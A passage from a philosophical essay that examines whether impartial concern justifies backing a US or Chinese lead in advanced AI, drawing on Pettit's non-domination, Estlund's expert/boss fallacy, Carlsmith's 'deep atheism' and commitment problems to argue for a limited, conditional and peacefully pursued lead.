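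These replies work much better for a small lead than for a decisive strategic advantage. A state could gain such an advantage peacefully, by investing more and hiring better researchers. Other countries might then have no way to refuse its demands or recover their independence, and the fact that nobody had died would do little to justify this to them.

Preventive war raises a further problem because the stakes in AI may be enormous. Suppose the leading state will decide whether a trillion future people have good lives, and a war killing 100 million people would raise A's chance of leading by one percentage point. If A is certainly the better state, the war's expected gain is ten billion good lives. If the supporter is only 55% sure of this, the expected gain is still one billion, ten times the number of people killed. Lower confidence in premise 3 is therefore not enough to rule out the war.

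This reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that it is rational to believe in God because an eternal reward outweighs anything a believer could lose. As Mizrahi explains, critics answer that the same reasoning supports belief in any other god who promises eternal rewards. In the AI case, B takes the place of the rival god. A supporter can't say that even a small chance that A is better justifies a war, because there is also a chance that B is better and the stakes are the same. Only the difference between the two chances matters, but in the example it is ten percentage points, which is still enough to favour war.

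The war is a bad bet because it might destroy the future altogether. At 55% confidence, about half of the trillion people can expect good lives whichever state leads. If the war raised the chance of human extinction by just 0.2 percentage points, the expected loss would be about a billion good lives, which would cancel the gain. A war between nuclear powers could easily raise the chance by that much. But if B had no nuclear weapons, the calculation might favour attacking it. Anyone who thinks killing 100 million people in such a war would still be wrong has to rely on premise 5, which concerns moral constraints.

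### Changing sides

If premise 3 is true of the United States, a Chinese official who cares equally about everyone has some reason to help the United States against her own government. If the United States became the worse of the two, an impartial American would have the same kind of reason to help China. Many people would call such help disloyal and see that as a good reason to reject the argument.

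The conclusion is not always absurd. Hans Oster, an officer in German military intelligence, repeatedly warned the Dutch military attaché in Berlin of Hitler's plans to invade the Netherlands. His warnings did little good, partly because Hitler kept postponing the attack and the Dutch grew sceptical, but few people today think Oster should have put loyalty to the German government first. Equal concern implies that loyalty to a state has limits, and in this case that implication seems clearly right.

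The argument doesn't imply the much less plausible claim that a slight difference between two states justifies treason, because treason does harm that ordinary support does not. The official would break promises and put her colleagues and family in danger. If every official who thought a rival slightly better gave it secrets, no government could trust its staff with dangerous information, including the details of an AI model's most serious flaws. This would make good governments less safe as well as bad ones.

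An official who wants to help can often do something less drastic, such as refusing to work on surveillance, publishing criticism, or emigrating to work elsewhere. These choices may still be very dangerous in China, and a reason to do something isn't always a duty to do it. Hall had fewer options once he knew the secrets of the atomic bomb, but nothing forced him to share them.

An impartial supporter also wouldn't usually have to change sides after every election, because a state's durable benevolence doesn't depend only on the government now in office. One bad president should lower her estimate of the United States somewhat, but need not reverse it unless the decisive period is likely to fall during his term or his presidency shows that later governments will be worse too.

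Someone who supports a state for impartial reasons can't rule out changing sides. An American who tells Kenyans to support the United States because it is the more benevolent state also implies that they should stop if it no longer is. A patriot who uses the impartial argument to win foreign support may not like this conclusion, but Kenyans can reasonably draw it.

### Companies, people and AI systems

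None of the five premises requires A to be a state. A company, a political faction, one person or an AI system might be more benevolent than any government.

Some people already trust AI companies more than politicians. In the replies to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, one commenter gives President Trump at most half marks for humanity and good judgement, but says that some leaders of American AI companies have "pretty awesome politics". The commenter cites Sam Altman's support for a universal basic income and Amodei's hope that AI will cure diseases and help poor countries develop, and credits Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for his team's scientific work, but admits that some of this could be posturing. If it isn't, the impartial argument might support giving one of these men control of the most capable systems and keeping those systems from the government.

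The same commenter also values American democracy because it keeps the future out of one person's hands, which is the better reason. Company leaders have commercial reasons to sound benevolent, and none has ever had unchecked power. Their companies also have weaker internal checks than a democracy. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but staff and investors pressured it into reinstating him within five days. A company can also change its chief executive or owners, or have to obey a government, so its benevolence may be less durable than that of the state it operates in.

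A company can try to bind itself. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the character that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that this document tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Such a rule is useful here because it applies to its own author, however good the author's intentions. But Anthropic writes the document and trains the models, so it could presumably change both. In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) object that the company's appeals to constitutionalism and virtue ethics risk obscuring who has power over AI behaviour and who is accountable for it.

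In theory, an AI system might be the best candidate of all, because it need not die or lose office and might stay benevolent for centuries. But nobody can yet reliably check what values a model has, and a mistake could last just as long. We probably have less reliable evidence about an AI system's benevolence than about any other candidate's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wanted to avoid choosing whose values an AI should have. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he says that the good guys don't build an AI around ideas its programmers think are good, such as libertarianism or socialism. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes his alternative, an AI that does what people alive today would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. It would act on those wishes to the extent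 that most people would then agree. This gives a Kenyan as much influence as a programmer in California. But programmers would still have to decide how to work out what a better-informed Kenyan would want, and everyone else would have to trust them not to favour themselves.

### Trusting only oneself

In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explores how this kind of distrust can spread. He uses "deep atheism" to mean a fundamental mistrust of nature and of bare intelligence, neither of which we can count on to be good. His main example is Yudkowsky, who fears that a superintelligence would pursue its goals to extremes, so that even slightly wrong goals could leave a future with almost nothing of value. The standard illustration is a paperclipper, an AI that turns everything into paperclips.

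Two sets of values may agree in ordinary life but conflict when taken to extremes. Carlsmith borrows a comparison from Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex. Several train lines run together through San Francisco, so it doesn't matter which one you take for a short journey, but if you stay on the wrong one, you may end up on the opposite side of the Bay Area. Similarly, most moral theories agree that stealing from the poor is bad, but a superintelligence that followed any one of them to its limit might create a world that supporters of the others would hate.

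Carlsmith asks why the argument should apply only to AI. Two people who both want to maximise pleasure could disagree about which kind is best, and each might regard the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. People also have conflicting desires, which they may resolve in different ways. Carlsmith thinks the hope that everyone would reach similar values after enough reflection is a convenient assumption that still needs a defence. Without that assumption, a person might conclude that every other human is a kind of paperclipper. And since reading a book or falling in love could change that person's values, they might eventually trust only their present self.

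Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and he says that Yudkowsky doesn't either. He thinks many people would do far better than paperclips if they gained absolute power. But he thinks some of the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's view push toward this conclusion, and supporters of a national lead could reason similarly. An American might start by distrusting the Chinese Communist Party with advanced AI, then distrust the American party she opposes, and finally trust only the company she works for, each time because she thinks the people she excludes have the wrong values.

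An impartial supporter has another reason to resist. A state is benevolent if it uses power for the good of everyone, whether or not it shares her values. People in Kenya and China may want things she cares little about, and their interests count as much as hers. If she ranks states by how closely their values match hers, she is no longer applying premise 1.

Another reply, from a reader of Carlsmith's essay, is itself a charge of proving too much. If adding powerful agents with different values always made things worse for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, since each new person has different values and reduces our share of power. But few people think they would be better off if the world had 800 million people instead of eight billion. The reader accepts that the case would be different if the newcomers were warlike or united against everyone else. So the reply is an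 argument against distrusting others in general, but not against distrusting a single state that could overpower all the rest.

Carlsmith concludes that the problem is partly about the balance of power. People live together reasonably well without sharing the same values, partly because checks and balances keep anyone from becoming a dictator. But even with a balance of power, people could suffer badly if none of the powerful cared about them. Good agents therefore need enough power to protect themselves, but not enough to rule everyone. For states, this suggests keeping the more benevolent ones strong without making any of them dominant.

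### Four possible answers

If equal concern justifies a bloodless conquest or rule by an unusually kind company, a supporter could accept those conclusions, however unwelcome. She might argue that moral intuitions have often been wrong. Many educated Victorians, for example, found empire acceptable.

But we can reject an argument because its conclusion is implausible. Doulas and Welchance's *Against philosophical proofs against common sense* describes the widespread view that it is much more certain that things move than that the premises of Zeno's arguments against motion are true. Most people are likewise more certain that killing 100 million people to help a better state win would be wrong than they are of any forecast of how China or the United States would use superintelligence. Victorian attitudes to empire show that confident moral judgements can be mistaken, but that mistake was to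 let powerful people do too much, so it gives us little reason to let them do more.

Another answer is to take premise 5 seriously and add moral constraints, such as rules against conquest, killing civilians and seizing power illegally. These rule out the worst cases even when the expected benefits outweigh the harms, but they may sometimes require us to accept a much worse future. If we allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, supporters of an AI lead will often claim that the stakes are high enough. Constraints on means also don't rule out a state becoming dominant through ordinary research and investment. Ruling that out would require a further objection to domination itself.

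A supporter could instead limit the argument to small leads, since most real choices affect only those. The argument would then no longer support rule by one state, let alone one person. But she couldn't appeal to trillions of future lives to justify the downsides of a small lead, and she would need some reason to think the lead will stay small.

Finally, we could judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it, rather than judging a single act. Suppose that American and Chinese supporters each think their own state's lead would be 100 units better for the world than the other's. Each group can raise its state's chance of leading by five percentage points through sabotage that does 2 units of damage to the world. Each expects its sabotage to do 5 units of good and 2 of harm, so both think it justified. But if both do it, their efforts cancel out and the world is 4 units worse off.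 If both groups instead protected their own models from theft, the balance between the states might again hardly change, but fewer criminals would get hold of dangerous models.

People who are wrong about which state is better feel as sure as people who are right. The rule "Use drastic means only if your state really is the better one" would therefore restrain nobody, since supporters of both states would think it permitted them to act. A useful rule has to work tolerably well even when mistaken people follow it, and this is a reason for someone who is sure she is right to obey a rule designed partly for people who are wrong. A useful rule also has to allow for people who break it, so it should let a state defend itself against sabotage.

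No single answer to the objection is enough. Small leads remove most of the danger but may grow, and constraints on what people do don't limit how powerful a state becomes. Asking what general rule people would accept helps with both problems, because nobody who might lose would want a rule that let the winner take everything. The surviving version of the argument supports a limited lead, pursued openly by peaceful, reversible means, for the state that seems more benevolent after taking other people's disagreement seriously. An American and a Chinese citizen could both follow it in support of different states, and neither would do the world much harm if wrong.

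## Domination, consent and conditional support

Premise 5 is that no moral constraint forbids supporting state A. A state could become dominant peacefully, so a constraint that ruled out even peaceful dominance would have to concern the power itself. Philip Pettit argues that people who live under someone else's power are unfree even if that person is kind. David Estlund argues that knowing what is best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. If they are right, even a perfectly benevolent leading state could wrong people.

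### The kind master

In an interview with Persuasion, Pettit describes a slave whose master is so gentle and gullible that the slave can do almost anything he likes. The Romans still considered such a slave unfree, because he could do these things only as long as his master let him. This is domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere with you at will, even if it never does.

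In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit reaches this view by comparing theories of freedom. Thomas Hobbes thought an obstacle makes me unfree only if it stops me from doing what I want. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, so he required every door to be open, including those I don't want to go through. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut them. *Republicanism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a slave would otherwise become freer by getting better at pleasing his master.

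The same entry applies the idea to a colony whose imperial rulers mostly leave it alone. Joseph Priestley wrote in 1769 that the lightly governed American colonies were still in servitude, because a power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

Suppose Kenya's hospitals, tax office and power grid all came to depend on American AI models, and the US government never interfered. Even without being threatened, Kenyan ministers might avoid voting against the United States at the United Nations in case it raised the price or cut off the service, much as a slave studies his master's moods.

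Some critics think non-domination is only an obscure name for security from interference. If so, a durably benevolent state that reliably left other countries alone would make them free. The Stanford entry replies that the aim is to make the master less of a master, not a better person. I think the critics are right that a reliable master is much less objectionable than an unpredictable one. But even someone who cares only about security has reason to want the master's power reduced, since nobody can be sure his kindness will last.

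### What makes you boss?

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this entitles them to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but her right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

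*The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) gives a religious example. If knowing best were enough to give people the right to rule, the truth of Catholicism would give Catholics the right to rule everyone. And if Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide whether Catholicism was true.

Estlund thinks a claim to know best can justify authority only if the claim is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, including many that are mistaken. He excludes vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others. A Kenyan who doubts that the United States is benevolent, because of the invasion of Iraq or the closure of USAID, is clearly not vicious or crazy. So even if premise 3 is true, it doesn't entitle the United States to rule her.

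The economist Bryan Caplan replied to Estlund in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a better reason than "because there are more of us". But Estlund defends democracy for its procedure, not for the size of its majorities. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is fairly good at finding the truth and all reasonable people can see that it is. A private citizen who punishes someone on his own authority acts wrongly even if that person is guilty. A state that used AI to enforce its own judgement abroad would also act wrongly, even if its judgement were correct.

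Reasonable people might also reject democracy, in which case Estlund's test could rule out every government. This is a serious problem within a country, where somebody has to make the laws, but less so between countries, because Kenya already has a government and doesn't need an American or Chinese one. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund hasn't ruled out every form of rule by experts, but suggests that how a decision is made may affect which options are feasible. For example, other countries might admit inspectors they had helped to choose but refuse those sent by the leading state.

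There may be an exception to the need for consent. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to an authority, the authority can bind you as if you had consented. A supporter might claim that Kenya would be wrong to reject leadership that could prevent a catastrophe. Kenya might well be wrong to reject an international inspectorate that all reasonable people could see was competent and fair. But it is much harder to see why Kenya would be wrong to reject a single state's unlimited power, especially when an inspectorate might also prevent the catastrophe.

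### Going badly and wronging people

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should choose the rules that AI systems follow. They distinguish two objections to letting experts choose. The first is that the results tend to be bad, because experts may be biased or may not know what is good for other people. The second is that experts would be imposing their values on others, which could be wrong even if the results were good.

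The paper is about AI models, but the distinction applies to states too. Suppose the leading state used AI to run Kenya's vaccination programme and saved more lives than the Kenyan government could have. If Kenya's parliament had no power to refuse, only the second complaint would apply. Evidence of A's benevolence can answer the first complaint, which concerns premises 3 and 4, but not the second, which concerns premise 5.

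Neither complaint necessarily succeeds. Steingrüber and Baum point out that people sometimes vote against their own interests, so giving them a say might not improve the results. On the second complaint, they ask whether people are being coerced. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce you if you can easily use another assistant or go to the shop yourself, but it might if everyone had to shop through it. Likewise, whether a leading state coerces other countries depends partly on whether those countries have alternatives.

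### Countries with little say

Vashistha (2026) argues in the TIME essay *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* that people outside the two leading countries should have a say in what AI is for and how it is governed. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports the essay's figures. The United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10%, and all other countries together 18%. Per person, the United States received roughly 75 times as much as those other countries. Three-quarters of the researchers who published at a leading AI conference in 2025 worked for American or Chinese employers.

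A country is at risk of domination when it depends on a supplier that it can't replace and whose decisions it can't influence. Merely having few chips doesn't mean that it is dominated, any more than having no car industry does. A large American or Chinese lead would make this kind of dependence more likely, because the other country's models would be a poorer substitute.

Countries outside the contest have some bargaining power. ORF Middle East notes that the largest and fastest-growing groups of users are in countries such as India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria, but calls the resulting leverage "largely unrealised". Both powers want these countries' support. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping said AI development should be a "symphony of international cooperation", not one country's solo performance, according to Financial Express' *The battle for AI hegemony*.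 Geneva Graduate Institute's *The Politics of Inevitability* says that countries that will probably never have a frontier developer are being asked to choose someone else's approach to governing AI. Having two powers to choose between is better than depending on one, but it doesn't give these countries a say in how either power behaves.

The leading state also cannot treat the use of its products as consent to its power. John Locke claimed that people consent to a government by enjoying its benefits. Estlund objects that people could then consent without realising it. A Kenyan doctor who uses an American model to read an X-ray has at most agreed to the model's terms of service.

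### Three replies

The supporter can reply that she only wants A to lead, not to rule. This is a good answer while the lead is a few months. Having models half a year ahead doesn't let the United States impose its will on the world, so Estlund's question hardly arises. The reply fails if the lead grows into a "runaway advantage", as Amodei fears it might. A state with that advantage would dominate others even if it never gave an order or claimed any authority. A supporter who knows that her efforts might produce this result can't excuse herself by saying that she only wanted a six-month lead.

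Another reply is that a worse state's lead would dominate people more. Domination comes in degrees, but the degree depends on how far the powerful state can interfere and who can stop it. If the law gives a cruel master and a kind one the same power, their slaves are equally dominated, even though the cruel master treats his slaves worse. American courts and elections would make an American lead less dominating for people abroad only to the extent that those people could use them. A free press and sympathetic members of Congress help a little. Otherwise, the reply is about how well A would treat people, which premise 3 already covers.

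The last reply is that someone who counts domination as a harm can still choose the option with less of it. The Stanford entry says that freedom from domination is one good among others, so we can include it in the calculation. In an earlier example, a supporter who was 90% sure of A's benevolence expected a decisive advantage to add 22 to the value of the future and a small lead to add 2.5. Suppose that living under a decisive advantage is itself a loss of 20, whoever holds it. The decisive advantage then adds only 2, so she should prefer the small lead. If the only choice were between decisive advantages for A and for B, she should still choose A's, because the loss of 20 would be the same in both cases.

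This reply works only if some state is certain to dominate. Supporters who fear the rival often overlook the possibility that no state has to. The reply also fails if the ban on dominating people is a constraint, as the philosopher Rainer Forst suggests, that holds even when breaking it would reduce domination overall. We don't usually think that a person may enslave ten people to stop someone else from enslaving 20.

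*The Domination of States* makes a related objection to using power over one state to free its people. It argues that dominating a state also dominates its people, even if the state doesn't represent them. It also argues that the freedom individuals gain can't make up for this, because domination is a continuing relationship rather than a single act. On this view, using an American advantage to bring down the Chinese government would wrong Chinese citizens even if most of them disliked that government. I doubt this is always true. People in a death camp would probably accept domination by their rescuers for a while, but they would reasonably expect it to end. Domination based on a decisive advantage in AI might not end.

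Premise 5 therefore holds for a modest lead that other countries can resist or do without, but not for a permanent and unchecked advantage, unless every alternative is at least as dominating. In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Pettit wants every human being to belong to a free people, and every free people to be free from domination by the others. A supporter who accepts this has to choose the most benevolent state and also find ways for other countries to control what that state does to them.

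### Terms for support

Conditional support for a state's lead depends on stated terms and ends if the state breaks them. Some of the terms could come from Amodei's existing proposals.

Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes that a coalition of democracies get ahead in AI by securing its supply chain, expanding quickly and keeping chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer to share the benefits with a growing group of countries that supported its strategy. Eventually, even its worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than competing. The proposal sets conditions for the countries that receive the benefits, but an impartial supporter would want conditions for the coalition too.

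She should also ask whether countries could refuse the offer. Pettit says that a reward adds to your options if you can turn it down, but reduces your freedom if you can't, however welcome it is. A country could easily refuse better translation software, but if it needs the coalition's models to protect its hospitals from cyber attack, it may have to accept whatever foreign policy the coalition asks for in return. Basic medicine and cyber defence should therefore go to every country, whether or not it joins the coalition.

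Amodei's January 2026 limits on surveillance and propaganda apply to what democracies do at home, where he thinks existing law may not be enough. The American government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out how loyal each citizen was. He would support new civil liberties laws, perhaps even a constitutional amendment. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there would be too few "fingers on the button", so a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

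These limits would do little for people abroad. American law already protects foreigners outside the country from surveillance much less than it protects Americans. Impartial limits would also forbid mass surveillance and manipulation of Kenyans, while allowing the government to spy on particular people for good reasons.

In September, Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and they could check some of this. Some of them should come from countries that don't have a frontier developer. Evaluators can report what a company is doing, but they can't stop a government from pressuring another country with a model the evaluators consider safe.

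Other states would therefore also need a share in decisions. The Stanford entry gives Pettit's example of Andrea, who asks Bob to keep the key to her alcohol cupboard and return it only at 24 hours' notice. Bob can refuse her a drink tonight, but he doesn't dominate her, because she set the terms and can get the key back tomorrow. Similarly, other states could agree to let the leader restrict dangerous models, as long as they can vote on the rules and end the arrangement.

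It would be hard to agree on how to allocate votes. One vote per state would ignore differences in population, while allocating votes by population would give China's unelected government about a sixth of the total. Steingrüber and Baum note that people may reasonably dispute the rules that any democratic procedure needs, and that a diverse group may agree on very little. It would be easier to start by requiring the consent of several states outside the coalition for each of a short list of decisions, such as cutting off a country's access to cyber defence.

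### Promises made before dominance

Even if A accepts all these terms, it may not keep them once it is dominant. Suppose A expects to gain 100 from advanced AI and promises to pass on 30 to the countries that support it. While A still needs their equipment, markets and engineers, they can withdraw that support if A breaks its promise, and A would then lose 50. Since A would keep only 30 by cheating, it has reason to keep its word.

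Now suppose A gains a decisive advantage. Its AI can design its own equipment and do the engineers' work, so A would lose only 5 if the other countries withdrew their support. By breaking the promise, A would keep the 30 and come out 25 ahead, so the other countries can no longer enforce the agreement.

They can foresee this, so they have little reason to rely on the promise. This is also bad for A, which may lose support that it would have repaid. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) calls this a commitment problem and argues that it can lead states to fight, because a state may prefer war now to a deal that its rival will be strong enough to break later.

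Even a sincere promise is insecure, because the government that makes it may lose the next election. Mill's safeguards for India, for instance, lasted only until Parliament chose to end them. A dominant state might still keep its promise because it was benevolent, but then the promise would give other countries no protection beyond that benevolence.

The remedy is for A to give something up while it still needs support. It could hand over goods that it can't take back, or let others keep control of something it will continue to need. It could also deliver its side of the bargain in stages, with each delivery earning the next stage of support. The most important deliveries should come first, because A might become dominant before the last ones are due, and nobody knows exactly when that would happen.

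### Which terms take effect early enough

| Term | What can happen now | Who can enforce it now | What would survive a decisive advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Companies can admit them | Evaluators, by publishing what they find | Findings already published |
| Bans on mass surveillance and propaganda | Legislatures can pass them | Courts, voters and companies | A law that the government might ignore |
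| Many hands on autonomous weapons | Armed forces can build this into their systems | Legislatures and officers | The design, until someone changes it |
| Shared benefits | Some deliveries | Supporters, by holding back the next stage | Medicines, methods and models already delivered |
| Votes for other states | A can sign an agreement | States that supply something A needs | Very little, unless those states can still stop the systems |

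Evaluators and early deliveries work best. Once a company has published a method for repairing software flaws, no later president can take that knowledge away from Kenyan engineers. The same is true of a vaccine recipe. Access to a model in an American data centre is much less secure, because the owner can switch it off. But handing over the most capable models would also give them to people who might misuse them, so the safest things to share early are defensive tools, medicines and safety research.

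Companies can also impose terms on governments, at least for a while. In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked these measures. OpenAI had quickly reached its own agreement with the department, which OpenAI said contained similar limits.

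This tested the January limits in a democracy that faced no emergency. The government tried to punish a company for insisting on them, which is a bad sign for how it would treat such limits once it no longer needed the company. But the company could refuse and a court could intervene, so the limits had some force while power was still divided. The surveillance exception protected only Americans.

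The department also had a reasonable argument that a private company shouldn't decide what an elected government may lawfully do. Estlund's question applies to Anthropic as much as to anyone. Limits passed by a legislature would have a better claim to authority than limits in a contract, and would probably last longer, since a company can change its mind, as Anthropic did about its safety pledge.

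### When support should end

A supporter should decide in advance what would end her support, because it is easy to excuse a state she has already helped. She should choose breaches that outsiders can detect and that would make later breaches harder to stop. Examples include expelling the evaluators, defying a court ruling on the use of AI, using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda in any country, and threatening to cut off another country's cyber defences to win a trade dispute. An open attempt to gain a decisive advantage would also qualify, even if A had kept every other promise. A late delivery of medicine would justify a warning and a pause in support, not an immediate end to it.

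Conditional support is useful only if withdrawal comes in time. Suppose that supporting A does 10 units of good if A keeps the terms and 50 units of harm if A breaks them and withdrawal comes too late. If withdrawal comes in time, support does neither good nor harm. Let w be the chance that it comes in time. If there is a 30% chance that A will break the terms, support is worthwhile only if

0.7 × 10 > 0.3 × (1 − w) × 50,

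which means that w must be more than about 53%. Unconditional support, with w at zero, would do more harm than good.

Some kinds of support are much easier to withdraw than others. A voter can change her vote, but only at the next election. An engineer can resign, but her employer keeps the model she helped to build, and AI may soon be able to do her job. A country that has already delivered its chips can't recall them. The Netherlands is in a stronger position because ASML's machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so it could slow American chip production even after delivering the machines. That leverage would last until the United States could make or replace the parts itself, which advanced AI might help it do.

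A threat to withdraw support also has to be believable. Suppose A's lead was worth 80 and B's 50, but A's conduct has worsened and its lead is now worth only 60. A supporter who simply compares the two will keep supporting A. If A knows this, it can break the terms of her support with little fear of losing it, as long as it remains slightly better than B.

She can avoid this by withdrawing support from A without giving it to B. A group of countries could stop supplying A and keep their restrictions on B, or spend the money on their own defences and on an agreement between the two. They might have to accept a somewhat higher chance that B would lead. One country acting alone would probably achieve little, because A could turn to another supplier. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan acted together, American companies would find it very hard to replace what they provide, so these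 countries should agree on the terms while the American lead is still only a few months.
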